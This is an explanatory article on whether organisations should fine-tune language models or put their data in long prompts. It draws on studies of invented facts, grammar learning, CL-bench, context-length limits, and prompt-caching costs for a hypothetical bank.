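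Another test required the model to combine two facts. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on 69 such pairs brought the model above chance, but prompting did much better overall. The fine-tuned model may have beaten chance through word association alone, linking "troff" with "yomp" because it had often seen both near "glon". That shortcut gives wrong answers for most other forms of the argument, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

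Real documents are more connected than lists of separate statements, so the researchers also built a small encyclopedia. They started with real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, such as that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. They kept the connections between the facts but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented ones, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". This produced 2,200 short articles. The wrong answers in the test were true of something else in the encyclopedia, so the model could not rule them out by their wording.

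Prompting led here too, but by a moderate margin that depended on the question:

- On trained facts in new wording, the prompted model did somewhat better.
- On reversed facts and on conclusions from two facts, its lead was larger.
- On categories about which the articles stated only one fact, namely the parent category, it did hardly better than the fine-tuned model, and both did poorly.

The fine-tuned model also scored above chance on reversed facts in this encyclopedia, so it partly avoided the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped it infer the answer. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can use wings to connect eagles to birds, even though no article says "eagles are birds". The near-zero score on celebrities is therefore a worst case. A bank's fine-tuned model would probably do better on products that its documents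 describe in several ways than on a fee that appears once in a table.

Because long prompts caused some interference between facts, the researchers gave the prompted model only about an eighth of the documents in the largest datasets. Many facts were repeated across documents, so the model missed fewer of them than that fraction suggests, but it still outperformed the fine-tuned model with less text.

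Model size also mattered. On some kinds of question, including those that combined two facts, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the encyclopedia in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. The main results come from a single model that predates reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A reasoning model might recover a reversed fact from its weights by listing candidates and checking each, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test this.

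### Training on a model's own inferences

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt, but not one it learned in training, can write out the reversed facts before training starts. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they gave a model a single sentence and asked for everything that follows from it. One worked example in their instructions turned "trillips are taller than zax" into several statements, including "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the entire training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asked the model what that document implied in combination with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original data and the new statements together.

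This raised the fine-tuned model's score on the celebrities almost to the prompted model's, and on many of the encyclopedia questions fine-tuning did better than prompting. The method also worked for the smaller model, which had struggled to use the facts in its prompt. Inferences drawn from the whole training set generally helped somewhat more than those drawn from one sentence or document.

Splitting documents into sentences, each used as a separate training example, increased the benefit. When a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second version from the first, so its error is small and training barely changes the weights. After splitting, the model has to predict the fact without that hint, and the weights change more. Splitting sometimes made results worse for the original documents, which had no added inferences.

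The method weakens the case for replacing fine-tuning with long prompts, since it gives a fine-tuned model much of the flexibility that makes prompting attractive. But it requires a model that reasons well over a long prompt, and it adds a step before training. A bank would also need to check the model's inferences before training on them. If the model wrote that "only the Harbour account costs £4 a month" when two accounts do, training would put the mistake into the weights, where staff could not find and correct it.

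### Rules that a model has to work out

A model can learn a rule from a description of it or from examples of its use. In a preliminary test of learning from examples, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure loosely modelled on derivatives in calculus, with some deliberately odd rules: 35<sup>x</sup> becomes x<sup>35</sup>, sin(x) becomes meep(x), and a product *u* × *v* becomes *v* × *u* plus the product of the two transformed parts. The expression 35<sup>x</sup> × sin(x) therefore becomes sin(x) × 35<sup>x</sup> + x<sup>35</sup> × meep(x). The model saw only expressions and their results. It then had to transform new combinations of parts that had appeared in the examples.

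Prompting did better with few examples, but its score stayed nearly level as the researchers added more, while the score after fine-tuning kept rising. Both methods handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones. With facts, by contrast, prompting led because the test used the information in a new way. Here, the number of examples each method could make use of mattered more.

Ghosh and colleagues' invented languages also require this kind of learning, and fine-tuning had the clearer lead on them. Each language has a grammar that builds strings in layers. In the lowest layer of one grammar, one symbol expands to "9 8 7" or "8 7", another to "6 5" or "6 4 5", and another to "3 1" or "1 2 3". The next layer joins these pieces in permitted orders, so "6 5 3 1 8 7" is a possible fragment, and further layers join the fragments into long strings. The prompt did not include these rules,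 so a model had to infer which pieces exist and which orders never occur.

The researchers compared both methods at their best settings. Fine-tuning could make up to 50 passes over the strings, and the prompt could repeat them up to 16 times. The extra passes helped fine-tuning get more out of the same strings, but repetition made prompting worse because it used up space that new strings could have filled. The researchers also checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods. The results tended to match when the methods had been given few strings and matched less as the methods learned more, which suggests that they learn the grammar in different ways.

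These results are consistent with the ones on invented facts. Strings from an invented language test whether the model has absorbed a regularity in its data, which is what training teaches it to do, whereas reversed facts test whether it can use information in a way that never appeared in the data. This difference may also explain why fine-tuning lost its lead once the grammar changed. In addition, the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested were small, and Lampinen and colleagues' results with their smaller model had shown that size can determine which method works better.

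For an organisation, the practical difference is whether anyone can write the rule down. A hospital can state in one sentence that every discharge letter must list the patient's allergies, so a model doesn't need to infer this from a thousand letters. Rules that experienced staff follow but cannot explain are harder to teach a model.

### One grammar book

Researchers have used Kalamang, the Papuan language in Google's demonstration of long prompts, to compare learning from stated rules with learning from examples. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. Hardly any Kalamang text exists online, so a model must rely mostly on the materials researchers supply to translate it. One person learned the language from the same materials to provide a human score.

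The score, out of 100, measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best models of 2023 scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, while the human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

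In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's example sentences and their translations from the explanations around them. Almost all the improvement came from the translated sentences, which casts doubt on the natural conclusion that the model had read the grammar and applied it. The researchers found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which models have seen in training but not often.

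A fine-tuned conventional translation model performed about as well as a large language model with the book in its prompt. The best-known success of long prompts, in translation, therefore came largely from learning from examples, and fine-tuning could match it. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

Neither result shows that models ignore written rules in general. Translating a sentence requires many small choices at once, and a sample sentence shows how they fit together, while a grammar describes them one at a time over hundreds of pages. Many office procedures are similar. A hospital that puts its manual for discharge letters in a prompt should also include a few finished letters, and test the model with and without the manual to see whether it is using the manual or just the letters.

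### Rules and procedures supplied in full

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, released CL-bench, a broader test of how well models learn from written material. It contains 500 sets of material, each with several tasks, for a total of 1,899. One set might hold the laws and court decisions of a fictional country, and its tasks might ask the model to decide new cases. Others contain product manuals, the rules of invented games, or measurements from an experiment. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each set and its tasks.

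The experts invented material, altered real material, or used obscure and very recent sources, so that models could not rely on memory. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so any score above that is a fair measure of what models learned from the prompt.

Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks, graded by GPT-5.1, and a model solves the task only if its answer passes every check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also uses the percentage of tasks solved as the headline score on its *CL-bench* page. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten leading models tested at launch, solving 23.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%, and the average for the ten was 17.2%. The table shows results by category of material.

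| What the model must do | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason with specialist knowledge | 8,300 | 25% | 18% |
| Apply a system of rules | 12,200 | 24% | 17% |
| Carry out a procedure | 8,500 | 24% | 19% |
| Find patterns in data, or reason within a simulation | 16,700 | 18% | 12% |

These scores understate how much the models get right, because a model can meet most of the requirements and still fail three tasks in four. If each task had 16.6 independent checks, a model would need to pass each check about 92% of the time to solve 23.7% of tasks (0.917^16.6 ≈ 0.237). Real checks are not independent, so this is only an illustration. For that reason, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), which tests a new prompting method on CL-bench, reports the share of individual checks passed alongside the strict score. Which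 measure matters depends on the job. A draft letter that meets 15 of 16 requirements saves a doctor time, while a payment procedure with one missing step may be useless.

Gemini 3 Pro partly failed a drone-delivery task, passing two of the four grading checks. The model was given the technical manual for a fleet of drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods to a place called Sector 4, in gusting wind, and told the model to use a command that would skip the safety checks. No such command existed. The model correctly refused to use it and offered an alternative, but left out the command to request airspace clearance, which the manual required, and did not specify which drone should fly and where.

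Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the material, 62% misused something in it, and 35% broke a formatting instruction. (The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several faults.) Stronger models ignored less of the material but misused it about as often as weaker ones did.

Prompt length can't explain most of this. Scores fell as inputs grew, but the average input was only 10,400 tokens, or about 26 pages. An organisation could fit its whole procedure manual into a current context window with room to spare and still find that the model skips a mandatory step.

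The kind of reasoning mattered more than the subject. All ten models solved over 29% of the tasks that asked them to apply legal and regulatory provisions laid out like a reference manual, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Tasks that asked for legal advice on a complicated situation were much harder, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on them. A bank could likewise expect a model to be better at looking up whether a fee applies than at judging whether a complaint deserves compensation, even with all the relevant rules in the prompt.

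Finding a pattern in supplied data was even harder, although those tasks also had the longest inputs. Prompted models had similar difficulty with hidden grammars, where they also had to discover the rule themselves.

More thinking time helped a little. GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one. But in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ordinary prompting worked best at the medium setting. Dou and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 gained nothing from extra reasoning on some kinds of task.

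The launch scores probably understate what the best models can do now, because they come from 2025 models and several generations have followed. But progress has not been steady. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5.1 and solved only 18.1% of the tasks. All ten models also worked from prompts alone, so the results don't show how a fine-tuned model would have done. Plain fine-tuning on 26 pages seems unlikely to have done better on tasks that require combining facts from different pages, given how poorly it worked with invented facts.

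Newer models have also had trouble learning to apply a rulebook well. In 2026 Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game that takes people dozens of sessions to master. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes. All three stayed far below an expert human, who scored 20 out of 21, and none improved with practice. A game requires many successive decisions, so it is a harder test than answering a question about a fee. The result is most relevant to an organisation that hopes a model will become good at a complex procedure by reading the manual and keeping notes on its attempts.

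### What training on domain text adds

Fine-tuning on a bank's fee table is a small operation. Hospitals and companies with much more text can also use continued pre-training, which continues the model's original training with ordinary documents from the field. The model learns to predict the next token across millions of pages, so nobody has to turn the documents into questions and answers.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, followed this process in eight of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 7.3 million German medical documents from the web, totalling 9.5 billion tokens. That is about ten thousand times GPT-6 Astra's input limit, so the documents could not have fit in a prompt. Training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers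 blended each trained model's weights with those of the original.

They saved 18 versions of each model along the way and tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice medical exams. To measure the quality of free-text answers, they had GPT-5-mini compare each version's replies to 216 medical prompts with the original model's and pick the better one.

The preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for the exam scores. Only six models gave usable curves for both measures, and the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.06), so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But separate scores for different qualities of the answers showed the same order, with helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelling off early while factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training.

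Training on this scale gave the models knowledge they could use without a document in the prompt. The larger models also came closer to matching models of the next size up that hadn't had this training. This is useful to a hospital that must run a small model on its own computers, perhaps because patient records can't leave the building. The benefit is less clear for an organisation with less text. The hypothetical hospital with 80 million tokens of records has less than a twentieth of the text the models needed to get most of the improvement in preference scores, and it could imitate its house style more cheaply with a few hundred letters in a prompt.

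The gains were also uneven. On 180 health conversations in German, scored against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models did better than before training, the same two that had improved most clearly on the exams. The GPT-5-mini comparisons had favoured the trained versions of all eight, so a hospital that judged a model by how professional its answers sounded could deploy it even though its medical knowledge had not improved.

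## How much of a long prompt a model can use

Models failed most of the tasks in CL-bench, though the tasks averaged just 26 pages of reading. An organisation that puts its whole dataset in the prompt may be relying on a model to use several hundred pages, or a couple of thousand. As their prompts grew, the small open models that researchers have studied most closely stopped improving well before their context windows were full, and then got worse. The best current models can find almost any passage in a million tokens, but they make more mistakes when they combine many passages from a prompt that long.

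### Advertised and effective length

The context window a supplier advertises, now about a million tokens for most leading models, is the most text the model will accept. A model's effective context length is the length beyond which more data stops improving its answers. Suppose the bank's model sorts 86% of messages correctly with 25,000 tokens of examples, 90% with 50,000, 90% with 100,000 and 84% with the full 274,000. Its effective length for this task is 50,000 tokens, but it could be different for another task.

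A score may level off because the data is repetitive, even if the model has not reached a limit. A new employee would also learn little from the five-thousandth message about a lost card. A falling score is clearer evidence of a limit, because a model that handled long prompts perfectly could ignore examples that added nothing.

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns when prompts were filled with up to a million tokens of examples. The researchers tested two small open models built for context windows of that size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Nvidia's Nemotron-8B-UltraLong. The models translated between English and either Javanese or Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with little high-quality training data. The researchers started with 128 tokens of material, doubled the amount at each step, and averaged most results over five runs.

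They compared four kinds of material:

- ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese
- instructions with their answers, all in the same language
- sentences paired with English translations
- sentences paired with translations into Indonesian, which is closely related to both languages

Most of the improvement came by 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality then stayed roughly level before falling in the last half of the context window. In some settings, Qwen eventually translated worse than it had with no examples, and its answers became much longer, a sign that it was no longer processing the prompt normally. Nemotron's quality declined more gradually.

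The table shows the results for sentences paired with English, scored out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Direction | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, best score (tokens of examples) | Nemotron, no examples | Nemotron, best score (tokens of examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese to English | 40.0 | 43.9 (262,000) | 48.7 | 51.7 (8,000) |
| Sundanese to English | 40.6 | 44.7 (262,000) | 46.2 | 49.7 (16,000) |
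| English to Javanese | 29.8 | 32.5 (65,000) | 35.8 | 39.9 (32,000) |
| English to Sundanese | 30.1 | 32.5 (131,000) | 32.3 | 35.8 (32,000) |

Qwen often kept improving slightly up to 262,000 tokens, while Nemotron usually peaked at 32,000 or earlier. Both models did best with no more than about a quarter of their context window filled, whatever the material or direction. The choice of model also mattered more than the examples. In three of the four directions, Nemotron with no examples beat Qwen's best result.

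The kind of material also mattered, and ordinary web text helped least. Instructions and answers in one language contained no translations, but they worked about as well as at least one of the two sets of translated sentences. An organisation without ideal examples may therefore get some benefit from well-structured text of another kind.

These results probably understate what a bank would gain from its own messages. Salim and colleagues took their examples from different sources than the test sentences because speakers of a neglected language rarely have a matching collection. The bank's old messages, however, closely resemble its new ones. The models were also small, and a larger one might make better use of the same prompt. But neither the mismatched sources nor the small size of the models explains why adding more text would make translations worse.

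### Why extra text can do harm

One proposed cause is that attention spreads too thinly. The model converts the relevance scores of the earlier tokens into shares that add up to 1. A token with a score of *s* gets a share of *e<sup>s</sup>* divided by the sum of *e<sup>s</sup>* over all the tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. Since *e*<sup>5</sup> is about 148 and *e*<sup>0</sup> is 1, the relevant token gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 others, but only 0.15% among 100,000. To keep its 13%, it would need a score of about 9.6.

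This does less damage when the relevant material grows along with the prompt. If the bank doubles its examples by picking them at random, the number about stolen cards also roughly doubles, so their combined share stays about the same. A single line in a fee table doesn't grow with the prompt, so its share shrinks. Salim and colleagues consider thinly spread attention a plausible explanation for their results, but they did not measure it.

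Another cause is that models make weaker use of the middle of the prompt, a problem researchers call "lost in the middle". Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, found it in Qwen-3-4B, a small model whose context window they had extended to 256,000 tokens. They filled the prompt with similar-looking key-value pairs and asked for one key's value. Accuracy was high when the pair was near the start or end of the prompt and dropped when it was in the middle.

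Li and colleagues connect this to how models track word order. Most current models rotate the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on its position, so attention depends on how far apart two tokens are as well as on what they mean. A model can learn to rely too much on distance. To discourage this, the researchers ran each training text through the model twice, the second time numbering the later tokens as if they were further from the beginning, and penalised any difference in the model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 31% to 83% on the same kind of lookup test at 64,000 tokens. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from training, which suppliers can change.

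The training texts may also be too short. If none of them is longer than 38,000 tokens, the model never has to connect two words 100,000 tokens apart during training. Zou and colleagues suspect this is why Meta's Llama 3.1 models did badly at 128,000 tokens, since the long texts in the models' final stage of training averaged about 38,000 tokens.

However, training on longer texts does not solve the problem by itself. Before adding their second pass, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on books in stretches of 64,000 tokens. The model averaged 85% on a set of long-prompt tests at 32,000 tokens but only 57% at 64,000, the length it was trained on.

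### Finding similar examples or using all of them

The effect of length depends on what the model has to do with the prompt. Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, ManyICLBench, using their ratio for how much a task depends on similar examples. Five tasks with high ratios are labelled "similar-sample" tasks, where a model can do well by finding the few examples closest to the question. They include the bank messages and CLINC150, the collection of requests to a digital assistant. Eleven tasks with ratios near 1 are labelled "all-sample" tasks, where no small group of examples is clearly the most useful. Most of these involve mathematics, logic puzzles or science questions, and one involves summarising news.

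The researchers tested twelve models from 2024, eleven open ones and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on prompts from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of them.

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | similar-sample | 36 | 73 | 78 | 77 |
| | all-sample | 48 | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | similar-sample | 39 | 73 | 78 | 66 |
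| | all-sample | 53 | 56 | 54 | 19 |
| Mistral Large | similar-sample | 49 | 77 | 78 | 62 |
| | all-sample | 61 | 61 | 50 | 17 |
| Mistral Nemo | similar-sample | 33 | 65 | 64 | 62 |
| | all-sample | 38 | 33 | 30 | 27 |

On similar-sample tasks, all twelve models scored highest at 32,000 tokens or more. Some had begun to decline by 64,000, but none scored more than about two points below its result at 32,000. At 128,000 the results diverged, and five models lost between 8 and 16 points. On all-sample tasks, many models were already declining at 16,000 tokens, and some small ones at 4,000. Large size did not prevent decline, since Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, was among the best models on short prompts and among the worst on the longest ones.

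A long prompt can interfere with skills a model already has. With shorter prompts, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that there are 36 ways to choose two things from nine, but at 128,000 tokens it answered 42. Its working on mathematics problems became repetitive and sometimes circular, and its news summaries ran past the single sentence the task required. On the logic puzzles, performance on harder problems declined at shorter prompt lengths than performance on easy ones.

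A ratio near 1 doesn't show that an "all-sample" task needs every example, because the ratio would also be near 1 if examples hardly helped. Zou and colleagues found that for some of these tasks, new examples were little better than repeats of old ones. The scores are therefore better evidence that long prompts can disrupt reasoning than that models missed something they could have learned from the examples.

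The bank's sorting job is a similar-sample task. With Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Zou and colleagues tried prompts that held only the 10% of examples most like each new message. By 64,000 tokens these worked almost as well as the full prompts, while prompts with only the other 90% did much worse. If the bank's model became less accurate before the prompt reached all 274,000 tokens, retrieval could cut the prompt to a tenth of its length with little loss of accuracy.

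A rulebook is harder to shorten when its rules affect one another. Suppose a bank's rule 12 allows staff to refund a disputed card payment of up to £500, rule 40 lowers the limit to £100 for accounts less than six months old, and rule 71 stops all refunds while the fraud team is investigating. A customer writes, "I didn't make this £300 payment." A search for similar text would probably find rule 12 but could easily miss the other two, because the message mentions neither the age of the account nor an investigation. To be safe, the bank has to supply the whole rulebook, and the model has to work out which rules change the answer.

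A 50-page rulebook takes about 20,000 tokens, which is longer than the point at which many 2024 models began to do worse on ManyICLBench's all-sample tasks. The comparison is rough because the benchmark contains examples, not rulebooks. The bank could make the rulebook easier for a model to use by placing each exception next to the rule it changes.

### The cost of training on longer texts

Since short training texts are part of the problem, suppliers could train on longer ones. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested whether this has drawbacks. They trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. For each model size, they varied only the length of the pieces, keeping the books, the total amount of text and the number of weight updates the same.

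Longer pieces of text improved the models' results up to a point, then worsened them. Scores for language understanding and factual questions peaked with pieces of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best with pieces of about 8,192. This happened at all four model sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights. When the researchers kept the pieces long but removed the connections between distant parts of a book, both the gain and the later loss disappeared, so length alone did not cause them.

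They explain the loss by where the model gets its information. If an earlier page names a character's home town, the model can predict the name by looking back, and training puts less pressure on it to store the fact in its weights. They also express this mathematically. Let *I<sub>k</sub>(ρ)* be the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must hold for the average error to be at most *ρ*, when the model can see *k* tokens. For any longer context *m*,

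*I<sub>m</sub>(ρ) ≤ I<sub>k</sub>(ρ)*

because a model that sees *m* tokens could ignore the extra ones and do whatever the other model does. The inequality shows that a model with more context can manage with less stored knowledge. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents came before each question, and none, four or all of them were from the question's field. Models trained with a larger number of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse when the test had no documents, and worse still when the documents supported a wrong answer.

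None of the tests in the first experiment used a long prompt, so the results show how training on long texts affects a model's other abilities, not how much of a long prompt it can use. The models were also tiny by current standards, and suppliers usually train on shorter texts first and extend the window later. The clearest sign of a similar loss of ability in released models is that the long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 did worse on ordinary short tests than the short-window versions, despite more training.

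This trade could be worth making for an organisation that relies on long prompts, since the facts it cares about are in the prompt. The risk is that the model has less to fall back on if a document is missing or wrong. The same applies to organisations that fine-tune a model on prompts full of documents, as in the exam experiment.

### Current models

Suppliers now publish results for prompts of up to a million tokens, mostly on two tests. In MRCR, the prompt is a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a large network. In one version, "Parents", the model must name every point that links directly to a given point. In the other, "BFS" (breadth-first search), it must follow links outward from one point for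 several steps. Leaving out correct points or including wrong ones lowers the GraphWalks score.

Scores on MRCR rose rapidly during 2026. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, citing Anthropic's figures, gives scores at a million tokens of 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on prompts between 512,000 and a million tokens long. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge.

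The table adds figures from two secondary sources. The software vendor CodingFleet compared models from the first half of the year, and the website Agentpedia summarised Anthropic's own tests of a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.

| Test | Model | Shorter prompts | Longest prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 8 requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
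| MRCR, 8 requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
| MRCR, 8 requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128,000–256,000) | 26.3% (1 million) | CodingFleet |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) | Agentpedia |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) | Agentpedia |

GPT-6 Astra exceeds the older limits on finding information in a long prompt. It scored 100% with the eight requests spread through the conversation, which a model that lost track of the middle could not have done. The prompts were at least four times as long as those at which half the models of 2024 had started to do worse on similar-sample tasks, and many were far longer. A model this good should no longer have trouble finding the relevant examples in the bank's 274,000 tokens.

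Models have also become much better at combining information from across the prompt, but this still gets harder as the prompt gets longer. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents, where the search target is clear from the start, and 79.4 on BFS, where each step determines what to look for next. The rulebook resembles BFS in this respect, since the model has to read one rule before it can tell which others matter. Still, 79.4 at a million tokens is much better than the results of the models that faltered at 16,000, and a 50-page rulebook is only a fiftieth of a million tokens long.

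Independent results for the newest models are scarcer. Opper, a company that sells access to many suppliers' models, lists an independent score of 81% for GPT-6 Astra on "long-context reasoning", well below the model's retrieval scores. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes no long-context test.

A newer model does not always handle long prompts better. CodingFleet puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% on MRCR at a million tokens, less than half the score of Opus 4.6, and attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in how the model answers. A cheaper model can also do worse than a more expensive one with the same advertised window. In the early 2026 figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1% and the more expensive Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%. A bank that sorts messages with a supplier's cheapest model can't assume that model has the same effective length as the flagship.

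MRCR and GraphWalks also don't measure whether the ten-thousandth example still improves the answers, which is the most important question for many-shot prompting. A model could retrieve any example perfectly and gain nothing from half of them. The bank can test this by having the model sort the same few hundred held-back messages with 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 274,000 tokens of examples. If accuracy stops rising at 50,000, the remaining 224,000 tokens only add to the cost of every question.

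## Cost, upkeep and the availability of fine-tuning

If the bank puts all 10,003 sorted messages in its prompt, it pays for 274,000 tokens of examples every time a customer writes in. A fine-tuned model needs only the new message and perhaps a line of instructions, so once trained it costs far less per question. Prompt caching has reduced the difference to one that many organisations could afford. OpenAI, which used to let any customer fine-tune its models, is closing that service, so some organisations will no longer have the cheaper option.

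### How prompt caching works

A model must process the whole prompt before it answers. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys, which attention uses to score relevance, and values, which hold the information that attention passes on. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the sorted messages come first in the bank's prompt, their keys and values are the same whatever the customer writes, so the supplier can compute them once and store them.

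OpenAI caches prompts automatically. It stores the keys and values computed for the first question and reuses them for later questions that begin with the same text. The match has to be exact, so if the prompt opens with today's date, tomorrow's questions can't reuse anything after it. The bank can add a newly sorted message to the end of its list and keep the cache for everything before it, but if it reshuffles the list, it has to start again. Retrieved examples gain little from caching because they differ from one question to the next.

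The cost also depends on which part of the request holds the examples. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's main API moves the text in its top-level "instructions" field to the end of the prompt and charges the full price for it every time. A bank that pasted its examples into that field would pay 20 times the cached price.

Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for a cache that lasts at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for one that lasts at least 12 hours. Reading from it costs 0.05 times the normal price on the GPT-6.2 models and 0.1 times on most others since GPT-5.6. If *N* questions arrive while the cache lasts, with a write price of *w* and a read price of *r*, the cost of the repeated text is

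*w* + (*N* − 1) × *r*

compared with *N* without caching. At a read price of 0.05, the 30-minute cache pays for itself by the second question and the 12-hour cache by the third. Ten questions cost 1.7 times the price of one uncached prompt, where they would otherwise cost ten times. Each read also keeps a 30-minute cache alive for at least another half hour, so a bank with a steady flow of messages might need to write the cache only once each morning.

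Cached text still costs money because the supplier has to store it and the model has to use it. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts with about 90,000 tokens of examples. The model has 32 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values for each token, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. This comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or about 12 gigabytes for the prompt, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights. The model has to read those 12 gigabytes again for every token of its answer.

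Caching usually shortens the wait before an answer begins, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this. A customer who pays for a cache lifetime is guaranteed the lower price for that period, even when the system has to process the text again.

If a software company serves several clinics through one OpenAI account, one clinic might work out another's prompts by submitting guesses and checking whether they hit the cache. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate cache key to help prevent this.

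### The bank's monthly bill

The cost of the examples follows from a simple formula:

monthly cost = questions × prompt tokens × price per token

Suppose the bank receives 30,000 questions a month. In August 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 per million if cached. Sending all 274,000 tokens of examples with each question would cost about $41,100 a month without caching and $4,110 with it. Sending fifty retrieved examples, which come to 1,370 tokens, would cost about $205 a month without caching.

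These figures exclude the cost of cache writes, the customer's message, the model's answer and, for retrieval, the search system. They also exclude a surcharge for long prompts. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, and TrustList reports the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra. The bank's examples exceed that limit by only 2,000 tokens, so leaving out 200 of the 10,003 would halve the bill.

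Other suppliers price long prompts differently. In March 2026, Anthropic dropped its long-prompt surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which surprised Willison (2026, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*). At the time, Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens. The bank would have had to drop more than a quarter of its examples to stay within that limit.

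The next table uses the prices OpenAI listed in November 2026 and a prompt of 9,800 examples (about 268,500 tokens), which is short enough to avoid the surcharge. GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's model for everyday work, and GPT-6 Luna is a cheaper model for simple, high-volume jobs.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800, without caching | $64,400 | $16,100 | $806 |
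| 9,800, cached | $3,220 | $806 | $81 |
| 50,000 tokens' worth, cached | $600 | $150 | $15 |
| 50 retrieved for each question | $329 | $82 | $4 |

Writing the cache every morning would add about $81 a month for Astra and $20 for Sol. Answers can cost more. A category name takes only a few tokens, but current models reason before they answer, and Astra's reasoning can't be switched off. If each question used 200 tokens of reasoning and answer, the output would cost $240 a month on Astra and $60 on Sol, whichever prompt the bank chose.

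The choice of model affects the bill as much as caching does. Sorting bank messages is fairly easy, so the bank should test whether Luna is accurate enough before paying 40 times as much for Astra. If 50,000 tokens of examples are enough, the cached bill falls by about four-fifths.

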